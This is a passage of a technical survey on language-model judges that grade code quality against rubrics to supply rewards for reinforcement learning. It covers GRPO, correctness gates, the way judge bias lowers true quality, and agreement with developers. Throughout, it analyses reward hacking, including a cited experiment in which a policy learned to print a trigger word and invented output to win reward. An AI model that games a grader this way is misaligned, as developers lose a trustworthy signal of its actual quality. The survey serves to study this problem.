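# Language models as code-quality graders in reinforcement learning

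## How a judge's rubric scores become a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. It suits language models that write programs because a computer can score a program by running it against tests. But tests check only behaviour, and programmers also care whether a colleague can read the code later and change it without breaking something. To train for these qualities too, a second language model can grade the code against a written list of criteria, and the training algorithm can use the grade as a reward.

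The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *judge* is the model that grades the policy's code. Some papers call the judge a verifier or a generative reward model. The judge uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that usually carry weights. It either marks each *criterion* as met or unmet or gives it a score. *Code quality* here means readability and maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change working code. The judge's score is a *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for the quality people want. A policy can sometimes raise that number without writing better code, which is called *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that judges are vulnerable to it.

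### What tests leave unmeasured

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts how many exam scores are 50 or higher. Here is one answer:

```python
PASS_MARK = 50

def count_passing(scores):
    return sum(score >= PASS_MARK for score in scores)
```

And here is another:

```python
def count_passing(s):
    n = 0
    for i in range(len(s)):
        if not (s[i] < 50):
            n = n + 1
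        else:
            n = n
    return n
```

Both functions return 2 for the scores 40, 50 and 90, and they match on every other list of whole numbers, so a person can tell them apart but a test that compares inputs with outputs can't. The name `PASS_MARK` shows what the 50 is for, and a school that raises its pass mark to 60 has one labelled line to change. Readers of the longer version have to work out that "not less than 50" means "50 or more", and that the `else` branch does nothing. This is a nuisance in eight lines, but it leads to bugs in a large codebase, where the same unlabelled 50 might appear in a dozen files with three different meanings.

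*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve generated code. It ties maintainability to how easily people can analyse and modify code, two properties in the international software-quality standard ISO/IEC 25010. In source code, these depend on things like naming, structure, complexity and documentation. Kadam also cites a study in which automatic analysers found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 solutions written by ChatGPT.

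*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) offers more direct evidence, from people who decide what goes into real software. The evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from such projects, without telling them who or what had written each patch. Roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged, after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had in fact merged). Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but bad style and disregard for a project's standards were also among the reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is well behind current ones. Tests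 are also becoming less useful for ranking models, since the leading system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, according to Kadam.

### What the judge reads and what it returns

A training step starts with a coding task, and the policy writes several solutions to it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses for each prompt, although their prompts were questions in medicine and science. For code, the training system then runs every solution against the tests. It can give credit only to solutions that pass every test, or give partial credit for the share of tests passed. With all-or-nothing credit, the policy learns nothing when every solution fails. However, partial credit did not reliably produce a better final model in the controlled experiments of *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026).

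The judge then receives a prompt containing the task, the code and the rubric, and sometimes more. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes an optional reference solution, a known good answer to compare against, in its formal definition of a software judge. However, it cites experiments in which a reference solution generally did not improve the judging of code. For web pages, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a judge that receives screenshots of the finished page along with the source.

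A rubric can also give the judge context from the surrounding codebase. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had one model explore a repository and write criteria that fit its interfaces and conventions. They then gave a separate judge the issue description, those criteria and the finished patch, but not the record of how the coding agent had reached the patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can sway the verdict.

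A judge can score solutions one at a time or compare two and pick the better one. With comparisons, the judge doesn't need to keep a consistent scale across solutions. But comparing every pair of 16 solutions takes 120 judgements, while scoring each one takes only 16, and the algorithm still needs a number for each solution. Scoring one at a time therefore suits training better, and the rest of this section assumes it.

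Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes *holistic* grading, which yields one overall score, from *analytic* grading, which scores several dimensions separately. *Atomic* criteria reduce each item to a yes-or-no question. Dividing the verdict helps only if the resulting criteria are concrete. "The code is clean" still requires an overall judgment, whereas two readers could check and agree on "Every numeric constant other than 0 and 1 has a name." The rubric-writing instructions in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, rule out phrases such as "best practice" unless the rubric also defines the evidence that counts.

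A rubric can be a fixed style guide that applies to every task, or a new list of criteria written for each one. A style guide only has to be written once, and people can read it through and argue about it, but it can't cover everything that matters in a particular task. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria made a worse reward than lists written for each question. This may not carry over to readability, because what makes a medical answer good depends heavily on the question, whereas a variable called `n` is about as unhelpful in one program as in the next.

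The rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues are for code and specific to each task, but readability is a small part of them. Their criteria cover whether the edits are minimal, whether the patch meets the stated requirements, whether it avoids cheating, such as weakening a test, and whether it should run properly. The researchers used the scores to choose among 16 finished patches and did not train a model on them. Task-specific criteria can also be too strict. When patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7, a language model reviewed the criteria they had failed and classed 46% of those criteria as of little use, some because they required one particular fix.

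### From verdicts to a single number

The training algorithm needs one number per solution, so something has to combine the verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues write the rubric reward for one solution as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Weights are positive for desirable properties, such as "variable names describe their contents", and negative for undesirable ones, such as "the code contains unexplained numbers". A solution earns the points for a negatively weighted criterion by avoiding the property it describes. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a task with twenty criteria does not count for more than a task with four.

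In theory, giving a fault a weight of −2 has the same effect as giving its absence a weight of +2, but a judge may not answer the two wordings consistently. Gunjal and colleagues phrased their pitfall criteria positively, with wording like "the response avoids misinformation".

The judge can also combine the criteria itself. It receives all of them with their weights and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. In one study covering two domains, this worked better overall than combining separate verdicts with a fixed formula. The drawback is that a developer can no longer see which criterion a solution failed and check whether the judge was right.

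A rubric for the exam-score task might have four criteria, with weight 3 each for clear names and avoiding needless branches, and weight 2 each for avoiding unexplained numbers and including a docstring (a short description at the top of the function). The policy writes four solutions, A to D. Solution A is the short function shown earlier, which meets every criterion except the docstring. Solution C meets all four criteria but uses `>` instead of `>=`, so it leaves out anyone who scored exactly 50.

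| Solution | Names (3) | Branches (3) | Numbers (2) | Docstring (2) | Rubric score | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.8 | pass | 0.8 | 1.37 |
| B | no | yes | no | yes | 0.5 | pass | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | fail | 0 | −1.37 |
| D | yes | no | no | no | 0.3 | pass | 0.3 | −0.34 |

Solution C has the best rubric score but receives no reward because of a *correctness gate*, a rule that gives quality reward only to code that passes its tests.

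### From rewards to an update

The last column comes from GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Older methods train an extra model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose. The *advantage* of solution $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

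where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In the example the mean is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.4. The squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, and the square root of that is about 0.29. Solution A sits 0.4 above the mean, so its advantage is about 1.37. This follows the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the size of the group. Dividing by one less, as statisticians often do with samples, would shrink 1.37 to 1.19 and leave the order alone.

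The update then makes the text of A and B more probable and the text of C and D less probable, in proportion to the advantages and with a cap on how far a single update can shift the probabilities. Every token (a word or a fragment of one) in a solution gets the same advantage, and the policy does not receive the judge's verdicts. The update for solution B therefore makes both its tidy control flow and its poor names a little more likely. Training favors good names over poor ones only over many groups, in which good names appear with higher rewards more often than not.

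If the rubric scores are used alone, without the gate, the mean reward rises to 0.65. Solution C then has the largest advantage of the four, 1.30, so training reinforces a function that gives wrong answers. A milder remedy than the gate is to add a test reward to the quality reward. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) does this, using the share of tests passed as one term and giving quality slightly more weight. However, a sum lets high quality make up for failed tests. If solution C passed nine tests in ten, equal weights would give it 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, ahead of the 1.8 for solution A, which works.

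*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. Its reward has one point for correct formatting, one point for passing every test, and a quality score between 0 and 1 that counts only if the solution has passed every test. The quality score rates the model's reasoning before it writes the code, but the same method would work with a readability score. In the table, solution D works but gets a negative advantage because it reads worse than the other working solutions. Adding the point for passing the tests, and leaving formatting aside, changes the rewards to 1.8, 1.5, 0 and 1.3, and the advantages to about 0.95, 0.51, −1.67 and 0.22, so solution D is now reinforced. The extra point therefore suits developers who want to reinforce working code even when it is ugly.

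In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) likewise advise rewarding secondary qualities only once the code runs correctly, where that is possible. Fan and colleagues point out another benefit of gating. When every solution in a group passes, a reward from tests alone is the same for all of them, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Adding a quality score makes the rewards differ again. Such groups become more common as policies get better at passing tests, so more of what the policy still learns comes from the judge's scores.

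That increases the effect of the judge's mistakes, and dividing by the standard deviation increases it further. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division enlarges advantages on questions where the answers barely differ. Suppose four solutions all deserve 0.8 and the judge wrongly fails one of them on a criterion of weight 2. The rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the misjudged solution gets an advantage of −1.73. One wrong verdict on a minor criterion has produced an advantage larger in magnitude than any in the table.

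### Linters, preference models and judges

Programmers have long used *linters* to check code automatically against fixed rules, such as a maximum line length or a ban on unused variables. A linter is quick and gives the same answer every time. It can require a constant to have a name, but a fixed rule can't determine whether the name is good, because that requires understanding what the constant is for. A judge might be able to assess that.

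A language-model judge can be used alongside conventional code-checking tools. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses penalties from the compiler, the linter ESLint and a judge to train models to write web interfaces. It attaches each penalty to particular lines and reduces it with distance from them, which gives a more precise training signal than one advantage for the whole solution.

A *reward model* trained on preferences learns from pairs in which a person or a model has marked one item as better. Fan and colleagues built their pairs by having a model improve or damage a piece of reasoning. The usual loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(s_a-s_b)$, where $s_a$ is the score of the preferred item, $s_b$ is the score of the other, and $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as $s_a-s_b$ grows. The trained model assigns scores without any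 list of reasons. Developers can change a judge's standard by editing a sentence in the rubric, but Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that changing a reward model's standard requires new comparisons.

A small reward model costs less to run than a strong judge. Fan and colleagues thought strong judges too slow and too expensive for a training loop. For example, a judge that evaluates ten criteria separately for each of 16 solutions needs 160 calls for one prompt.

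### Where the idea came from

Rubric rewards grew out of work on safety. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote down about ten principles and had a language model decide which of two responses fitted a principle better. Those choices trained a preference model whose scores served as the reward, so the principles shaped the policy only indirectly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) applied AI feedback to explicit safety rules and listed the ease of updating them as an advantage. Two papers extended the approach well beyond safety in July 2025. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* generated checklists for 130,000 instructions and used models and small programs to grade responses against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* fed rubric scores into GRPO, in the loop described above. Later, *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical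 Report* (2026) described a coding model trained on test results together with a rubric-guided judge. Its developers found that an off-the-shelf model did not follow the rubric strictly enough, so they trained a special judge on examples annotated by people. The rubric grades how the agent goes about a repair, such as whether it reproduces the bug first and checks the fix afterwards, but not how readable the code is.

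## What theory predicts when a model is trained against an imperfect judge

A judge can make random errors, such as misreading one solution and failing it on a criterion it meets. It can also make systematic errors, such as overrating the same feature wherever it appears. Random errors mostly slow training down, while systematic errors change what the policy learns, because it can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

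Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by writing the judge's score for a solution $y$ as

$$J(y)=q(y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the solution's true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Suppose a function has a true quality of 0.70, the judge adds 0.05 for heavy commenting, and one call returns 0.77, so the remaining 0.02 is noise. Averaging ten calls would reduce the noise but not the 0.05 bias. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average $B$ while average $q$ stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so they planted known biases in a judge for their experiments.

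### Random errors

Noise can give a solution's advantage the wrong sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the risk depends on how large the error is relative to the solution's true gap from the group's mean. If a solution's true score is 0.1 above the mean and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sign is wrong about one time in six. Over many groups, these errors occur in both directions and largely cancel, leaving the effect of the true gap.

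Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of verifier noise on short Python problems. With probability $p$, they inverted every test result in a group of solutions, which reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. The expected advantage is then $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, so at 20% noise it is 60% as large and still has the correct sign. An 8-billion-parameter model trained at that noise level finished within about one percentage point of the clean run, although the confidence interval allows a loss of nearly three. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise. Inverting the results of individual solutions did more damage than inverting whole groups at the same rate, though this comparison used few runs.

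*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for graders that accept or reject solutions. In its model of GRPO, the outcome depends on the rate at which the grader accepts good solutions minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If this difference is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not the performance it eventually reaches. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. In practice, though, training may end before a policy that learns slowly has caught up. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

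All of this assumes that the grader's errors are independent of what the policy writes. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, and they warn that this does not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

### When quality rises and when it falls

To see what a persistent bias does, suppose training shifts the policy from its starting probabilities $p_0(y)$ toward solutions with higher scores:

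$$p_k(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{kJ(y)}}{Z(k)},\qquad Z(k)=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{kJ(y)}$$

The number $k$ measures how far training has moved the policy toward higher scores. At $k=0$ the policy has not changed, and as $k$ grows, its probability concentrates on the highest-scoring solutions. $Z(k)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Noise that is redrawn on every call averages out, so $J$ here is the judge's average score, $q+B$.

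Differentiating the logarithm of $p_k(y)$ gives $J(y)-E_k[J]$, where $E_k$ is the average under the current policy. A solution therefore gains probability if it scores above the current average and loses it otherwise:

$$\frac{d\,p_k(y)}{dk}=p_k(y)\,\bigl(J(y)-E_k[J]\bigr)$$

Multiplying by $q(y)$ and adding up over all solutions gives the rate at which average quality changes:

$$\frac{d}{dk}E_k[q]=E_k[qJ]-E_k[q]\,E_k[J]=\mathrm{Cov}_k(q,J)$$

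*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity. Substituting the parts of the score, with noise independent of quality, gives

$$\frac{d}{dk}E_k[q]=\mathrm{Var}_k(q)+\mathrm{Cov}_k(q,B)$$

Quality rises only while this sum is positive. The first term can't be negative, and it is large when the policy produces a mix of good and bad code. The second term is negative when the judge's bonus tends to go to the worse solutions.

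The same calculation for the judge's average score gives $\mathrm{Var}_k(q+B)$, which is never negative. The training curve therefore rises or stays level even if quality falls, so a developer who watches only that curve can't tell when the decline starts.

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of working code. Tangled code has quality 0.40 and plain code has quality 0.80, and the judge scores both correctly. Over-commented code has quality 0.75, but the judge adds 0.10 for the comments and scores it 0.85.

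| Push $k$ | Tangled | Plain | Over-commented | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.565 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 16% | 59% | 25% | 0.749 | 0.724 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 58% | 41% | 0.819 | 0.778 |
| 50 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.840 | 0.760 |

Quality climbs steeply at first, because both of the kinds that gain ground are much better than tangled code. It peaks near $k=15$ and then slips as over-commented code displaces plain code. The bias has the same size throughout, but its effect changes. For a bonus $b$ that a solution either gets or doesn't,

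$$\mathrm{Cov}(q,B)=b\,f\,(\bar q_f-\bar q)$$

where $f$ is the share of solutions with the rewarded feature, $\bar q_f$ is their average quality and $\bar q$ is the average over all solutions. At the start, over-commented code is well above average, so the covariance is positive and the bias even helps a little. By $k=50$ almost all the competition is plain code, over-commented code is below average, and the covariance is about −0.0008. The variance of quality has meanwhile shrunk from 0.036 to 0.0004, too little to make up for it.

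Quality falls when the correlation between quality and bias is below $-\sigma_q/\sigma_B$, where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_B$ are their standard deviations, so the less quality varies, the weaker the negative correlation needed. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for bias and 0.10 for quality, the threshold is −2, which no correlation can reach. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.01, a correlation below −0.2 is enough. The second case applies to a policy that has already learned to write decent code, or one whose solutions differ only in matters of taste.

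An experiment on arithmetic problems supports the role of the covariance. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered an accurate grader so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and went on reasoning mostly soundly. Accuracy stalled at 64.3%, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to answers soon earning full reward whether or not they were right. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the accurate grader. Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Two quantities largely explained the outcomes: how often the phrase appeared before training (corresponding to $f$ in the formula) and how much better or worse than average the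 answers containing it were (corresponding to $\bar q_f-\bar q$). Phrases that went with bad answers led to collapse if they were common before training and tended to die out if they were rare.

The derivation simplifies real training in three ways. It holds the judge fixed, but the people training a model can replace the judge or rewrite its rubric halfway through, which changes $B$. It also treats quality as one number, but experienced programmers disagree about how many comments a function needs. Where they disagree, some would count as part of $q$ what others count as part of $B$. Finally, it lets probability move freely between solutions, but in a real network, rewarding comments in one task changes how the policy writes in others.

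Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this framework to study why trained models agree with users' false beliefs. They prove that the starting covariance gives the direction of change only for a small push. Under a strong push, a few rare solutions with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest and reverse that direction.

### Four equally good solutions

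GRPO's division by the group's spread magnifies a consistent bias just as it magnifies a single wrong verdict. Suppose four solutions pass every test and are equally readable, so that each deserves 0.70. The judge gives one of them 0.75 because of its extra comments. The mean of 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70 is 0.7125 and the standard deviation is about 0.0217, so the advantages are

$$-0.58,\quad -0.58,\quad 1.73,\quad -0.58$$

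A bias of 0.005 would give exactly the same four numbers, because the division cancels out its size. The bias is harmless in this group, where all four solutions are equally good, but repetition makes it harmful. A random error would favor a different solution in the next group, while the bias would reward comments again, including in tasks where they make the code worse.

If one of the three uncommented solutions fails a test and a correctness gate sets its reward to 0, the spread of rewards in the group grows to about 0.31. The commented solution then gets an advantage of 0.68, and the two other working solutions get 0.52. The gap between them shrinks from 2.31 to 0.16, although the judge's bias is unchanged. Bias therefore has the most influence on prompts where every solution passes.

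*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes the same effect with votes from people. When one list in a group contains an item named by only one of 40 people, that item can earn the same advantage as one named by all 40. The paper calls this a worst case, not a typical outcome. It also shows that pass-or-fail rewards are less exposed to this effect, because their spread varies by a factor of only about 1.5 across groups of eight that contain both passes and failures. Fractional scores, which rubrics produce, can lie arbitrarily close together.

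One remedy, used in a variant called Dr. GRPO, is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The commented solution's advantage is then 0.0375, less than a tenth of the 0.4 that solution A in the exam-score example would get. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a preference-trained reward model supplied the scores. The judge's bias still pushes training in the same direction, but less strongly.

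Keeping the division can make sense when scores are reliable, because small differences are then worth learning from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be very slow when a reward model's scores barely differ, even if it ranks every pair of answers correctly. But the division is a poor fit for a code-quality judge with small but systematic preferences, because it would amplify them.

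### Agreement with people is measured on one distribution of code

The usual way to check a judge is to collect some code, ask developers which solutions are better, and count how often the judge agrees. This measures agreement only on the collected code, and training then leads the policy to write code unlike it.

In the three-kinds example, the judge correctly ranks tangled code below the other two kinds but wrongly ranks over-commented code above plain code. It correctly ranks 89% of pairs of different kinds drawn from the starting policy, but only 47% at $k=5$ and about 1% at $k=15$. Accuracy falls even though the judge stays the same, because training makes tangled code rare and almost all the remaining comparisons are between plain and over-commented code.

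Razin and colleagues make the general point that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. A larger benchmark of ordinary code would not help much if such code rarely contains what the policy will learn to write. Developers would instead need to compare solutions sampled from the policy as training proceeds.

A grader with a lower overall error rate at the start of training can still lead to worse results. In another arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. They then halved the accepted range, so that it covered only answers that were too high or only ones that were too low. This second grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it led to worse results, probably because its errors all pushed the model in the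 same direction.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed the gap with rubric judges in medicine and science. They compared each judge with a *reference panel* of stronger judges that took no part in training. On the starting model's answers, their best training judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. During training, they looked only at criteria for which the policy had newly begun to earn credit, and the whole panel rejected 15% to 28% of those credits. The two figures measure different things because new credits are only a small part of all verdicts, but these credits are what the policy is currently learning to earn.

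### Overoptimization and the KL penalty

Researchers had measured a rise and fall in quality before rubric rewards existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked with models trained to follow general instructions. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized policies against those. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted

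$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the setup, and larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which puts the peak later and higher.

Gao and colleagues suspected that the fall occurred because the policy had moved to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The same could happen with comments in code. Well-behaved errors unrelated to quality can't cause the fall, because they waste some of the training effort but quality still rises. This is consistent with the covariance formula, since $\mathrm{Cov}(q,B)$ is zero for such errors.

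A common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the shifted policy $p_k$ is the one that maximizes average score minus $1/k$ times the KL divergence. With a penalty, training that runs to completion therefore stops at a fixed $k$, which could otherwise keep growing. In the three-kinds example, a penalty weight of 1/15 would stop the policy near its best, and a weight of 1/50 would let it go too far. The penalty does not correct the bias. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty acted like early stopping in practice, although they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

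Choosing the stopping point requires some knowledge of how good the judge is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ties the stopping point to the amount of data for reward models trained on preferences. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Making $K$ much larger than $\log M$ therefore risks overoptimization without the prospect of further gain. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 12%. An off-the-shelf language model with a rubric in its prompt has no comparable $M$, so developers can't use the formula to decide how far to trust it.

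## How far judges agree with developers about code quality

To know how far to trust a judge, users have to compare its verdicts with those of developers, but developers disagree about what makes code readable, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. If 70% of developers prefer one version of a function and 30% prefer another, a judge that always picks the majority's favorite agrees with a randomly chosen developer 70% of the time, the highest rate possible. Two randomly chosen developers agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). An agreement rate of 70% is therefore as good as possible on questions that divide developers this way, but poor on questions where nearly all of them agree.

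### Disagreement among developers

*Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) measured this disagreement on 120 short Java programs written by ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. The researchers first interviewed 15 developers, who compared programs in groups of three and explained what made some easier to read. They identified 12 aspects of readability from the answers, such as structure, naming, nesting and unexplained numbers. Then 390 programmers each rated about seven programs on these aspects and marked each program as readable or not.

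Agreement on the final label was low. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how often two labels for the same program differ, and $D_e$ is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the programs. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The programmers' alpha was 0.14. It was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones, so experience helped only a little.

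The programmers could agree on most programs and still have an alpha of 0.14, because even unrelated raters often agree when one label is very common. A majority called 93 of the programs readable and 16 unreadable, and the researchers dropped the other 11 as too close to call. If 75% of all labels were "readable", for example, shuffled labels would match 62.5% of the time. An alpha of 0.14 would put the actual agreement at about 68%, only five points higher.

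In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, the same group (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024) then measured agreement among developers with more in common. The ten Java developers worked at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, and had all worked on a shared codebase. Each rated the same 30 AI-written snippets on five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the snippets, was 0.78 for readability. It was highest for structure (0.81) and nesting (0.80), and lower for naming (0.67) and the use of familiar patterns (0.53).

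Sergeyuk and colleagues attribute the better agreement mainly to the developers' shared background. The developers' experience ranged from one or two years to more than ten, so that background was mostly a codebase and its conventions. But the study design had also changed. Everyone now rated every snippet, whereas each programmer in the first study had seen only a few, and the researchers suspect the missing ratings affected alpha. A five-point scale also records differences of degree that a yes-or-no label hides.

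The two statistics are not directly comparable either. The paper doesn't specify whether 0.78 describes one developer's ratings or the average of all ten, and averages are much more reliable. If it describes the average, the standard conversion gives a single developer's reliability as

$$r_1=\frac{r_{10}}{10-9\,r_{10}}=\frac{0.78}{2.98}\approx 0.26$$

The contrast between the studies may therefore be much smaller than it appears from 0.14 and 0.78. Still, colleagues plausibly agree with each other more than strangers do. If so, a judge that applies one team's style guide has a clearer standard to meet than one that grades readability in general.

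Written definitions may also help raters agree. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, needed human ratings of short descriptions of code. In an existing dataset, alpha was only about 0.2 for ratings of how well a description covered the code. They collected new ratings from nine people with master's degrees in computing, who received a written explanation of every score from 1 to 5. Alpha rose to 0.81 for descriptions of Java code and 0.69 for Python. The raters and the descriptions were also new, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the guidelines, and describing code is a different task from writing readable code.

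Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent individual raters. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) examined two older collections of readability ratings, most of them by computer science students. They drew 384 pairs of snippets from each collection, with both snippets in a pair rated by the same person, and looked for any rational explanation of the two scores, even ones they disagreed with. They found none for 32% of the pairs in one collection and 23% in the other. In one case, a rater called one snippet neutral and a nearly identical one readable. Experts can be inconsistent too. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged.

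### A judge's readability ratings against people's

Vitale and colleagues also tested a judge on these two collections. The first contains 100 fragments of a few lines each, with ratings from 120 people, and the second contains 200 whole methods, with ratings from nine. The researchers converted the five-point ratings into three labels (unreadable, neutral and readable) and asked GPT-4o to assign one to each snippet.

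For complete methods, GPT-4o matched individual raters' labels 44% of the time. A much smaller model that computes features of the code, such as line length and the wording of identifiers, matched them 58% of the time. Because raters disagreed with each other, a predictor that gives every rater the same answer could match at most 64% of the labels for methods and 47% for fragments, by always choosing the most common label. The small model was therefore close to the limit for methods, while GPT-4o was well below it.

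GPT-4o's main error was to rate too much code neutral. It agreed with developers on 74% of the fragments they rated neutral, but on only 15% of those they rated readable and 16% of those they rated unreadable. In training, a judge like this would often give every solution in a group the same score, leaving the policy nothing to learn from.

The comparison put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, though, because its prompt contained no rubric or definition of readability, while the small model had trained on other people's ratings from the same collection. GPT-4o still did slightly worse overall when given three examples of a particular reader's ratings. It dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. The result is a reason for caution about asking a model to judge "readability" without explaining the term, but it doesn't show how well a judge with a detailed rubric would do.

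Judges have agreed more closely with people on other tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, cites a correlation of 0.81 with human scores for programs translated from one language to another, against 0.34 for the best conventional metric. However, Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, point out that the human scores in that study came from only two people. Judges can also compare a translation with the original program, but they have no such reference for readability. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that, in the wider literature, judges can approximate human preferences on average, but their decisions change with the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt.

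Ratings by experienced developers would be the most direct test of a readability judge, because researchers can ask about readability itself and hold correctness constant. Szych and Schwerk found few studies in which people assess generated code. They designed a questionnaire with 14 statements, covering for example whether names reflect their purpose and whether the functions would be easy to modify. Developers used it to review three versions of a project, each written by a different language model. The static analyzer SonarQube had given all nine of the models' programs its top maintainability grade, so that grade could not distinguish them. The developers also raised points that automatic checks had missed. The study did not include a judge, but a similar questionnaire could test one.

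Conflicts between automatic measures are hard to settle without such ratings. In tests by Kadam, models revised their code in response to an analyzer's warnings. This reduced the number of warnings, but a judge rated the revised code lower for every model. The revisions may have damaged the code in ways the analyzer couldn't detect, or the judge may have penalized harmless changes.

### Predicting the choices of working developers

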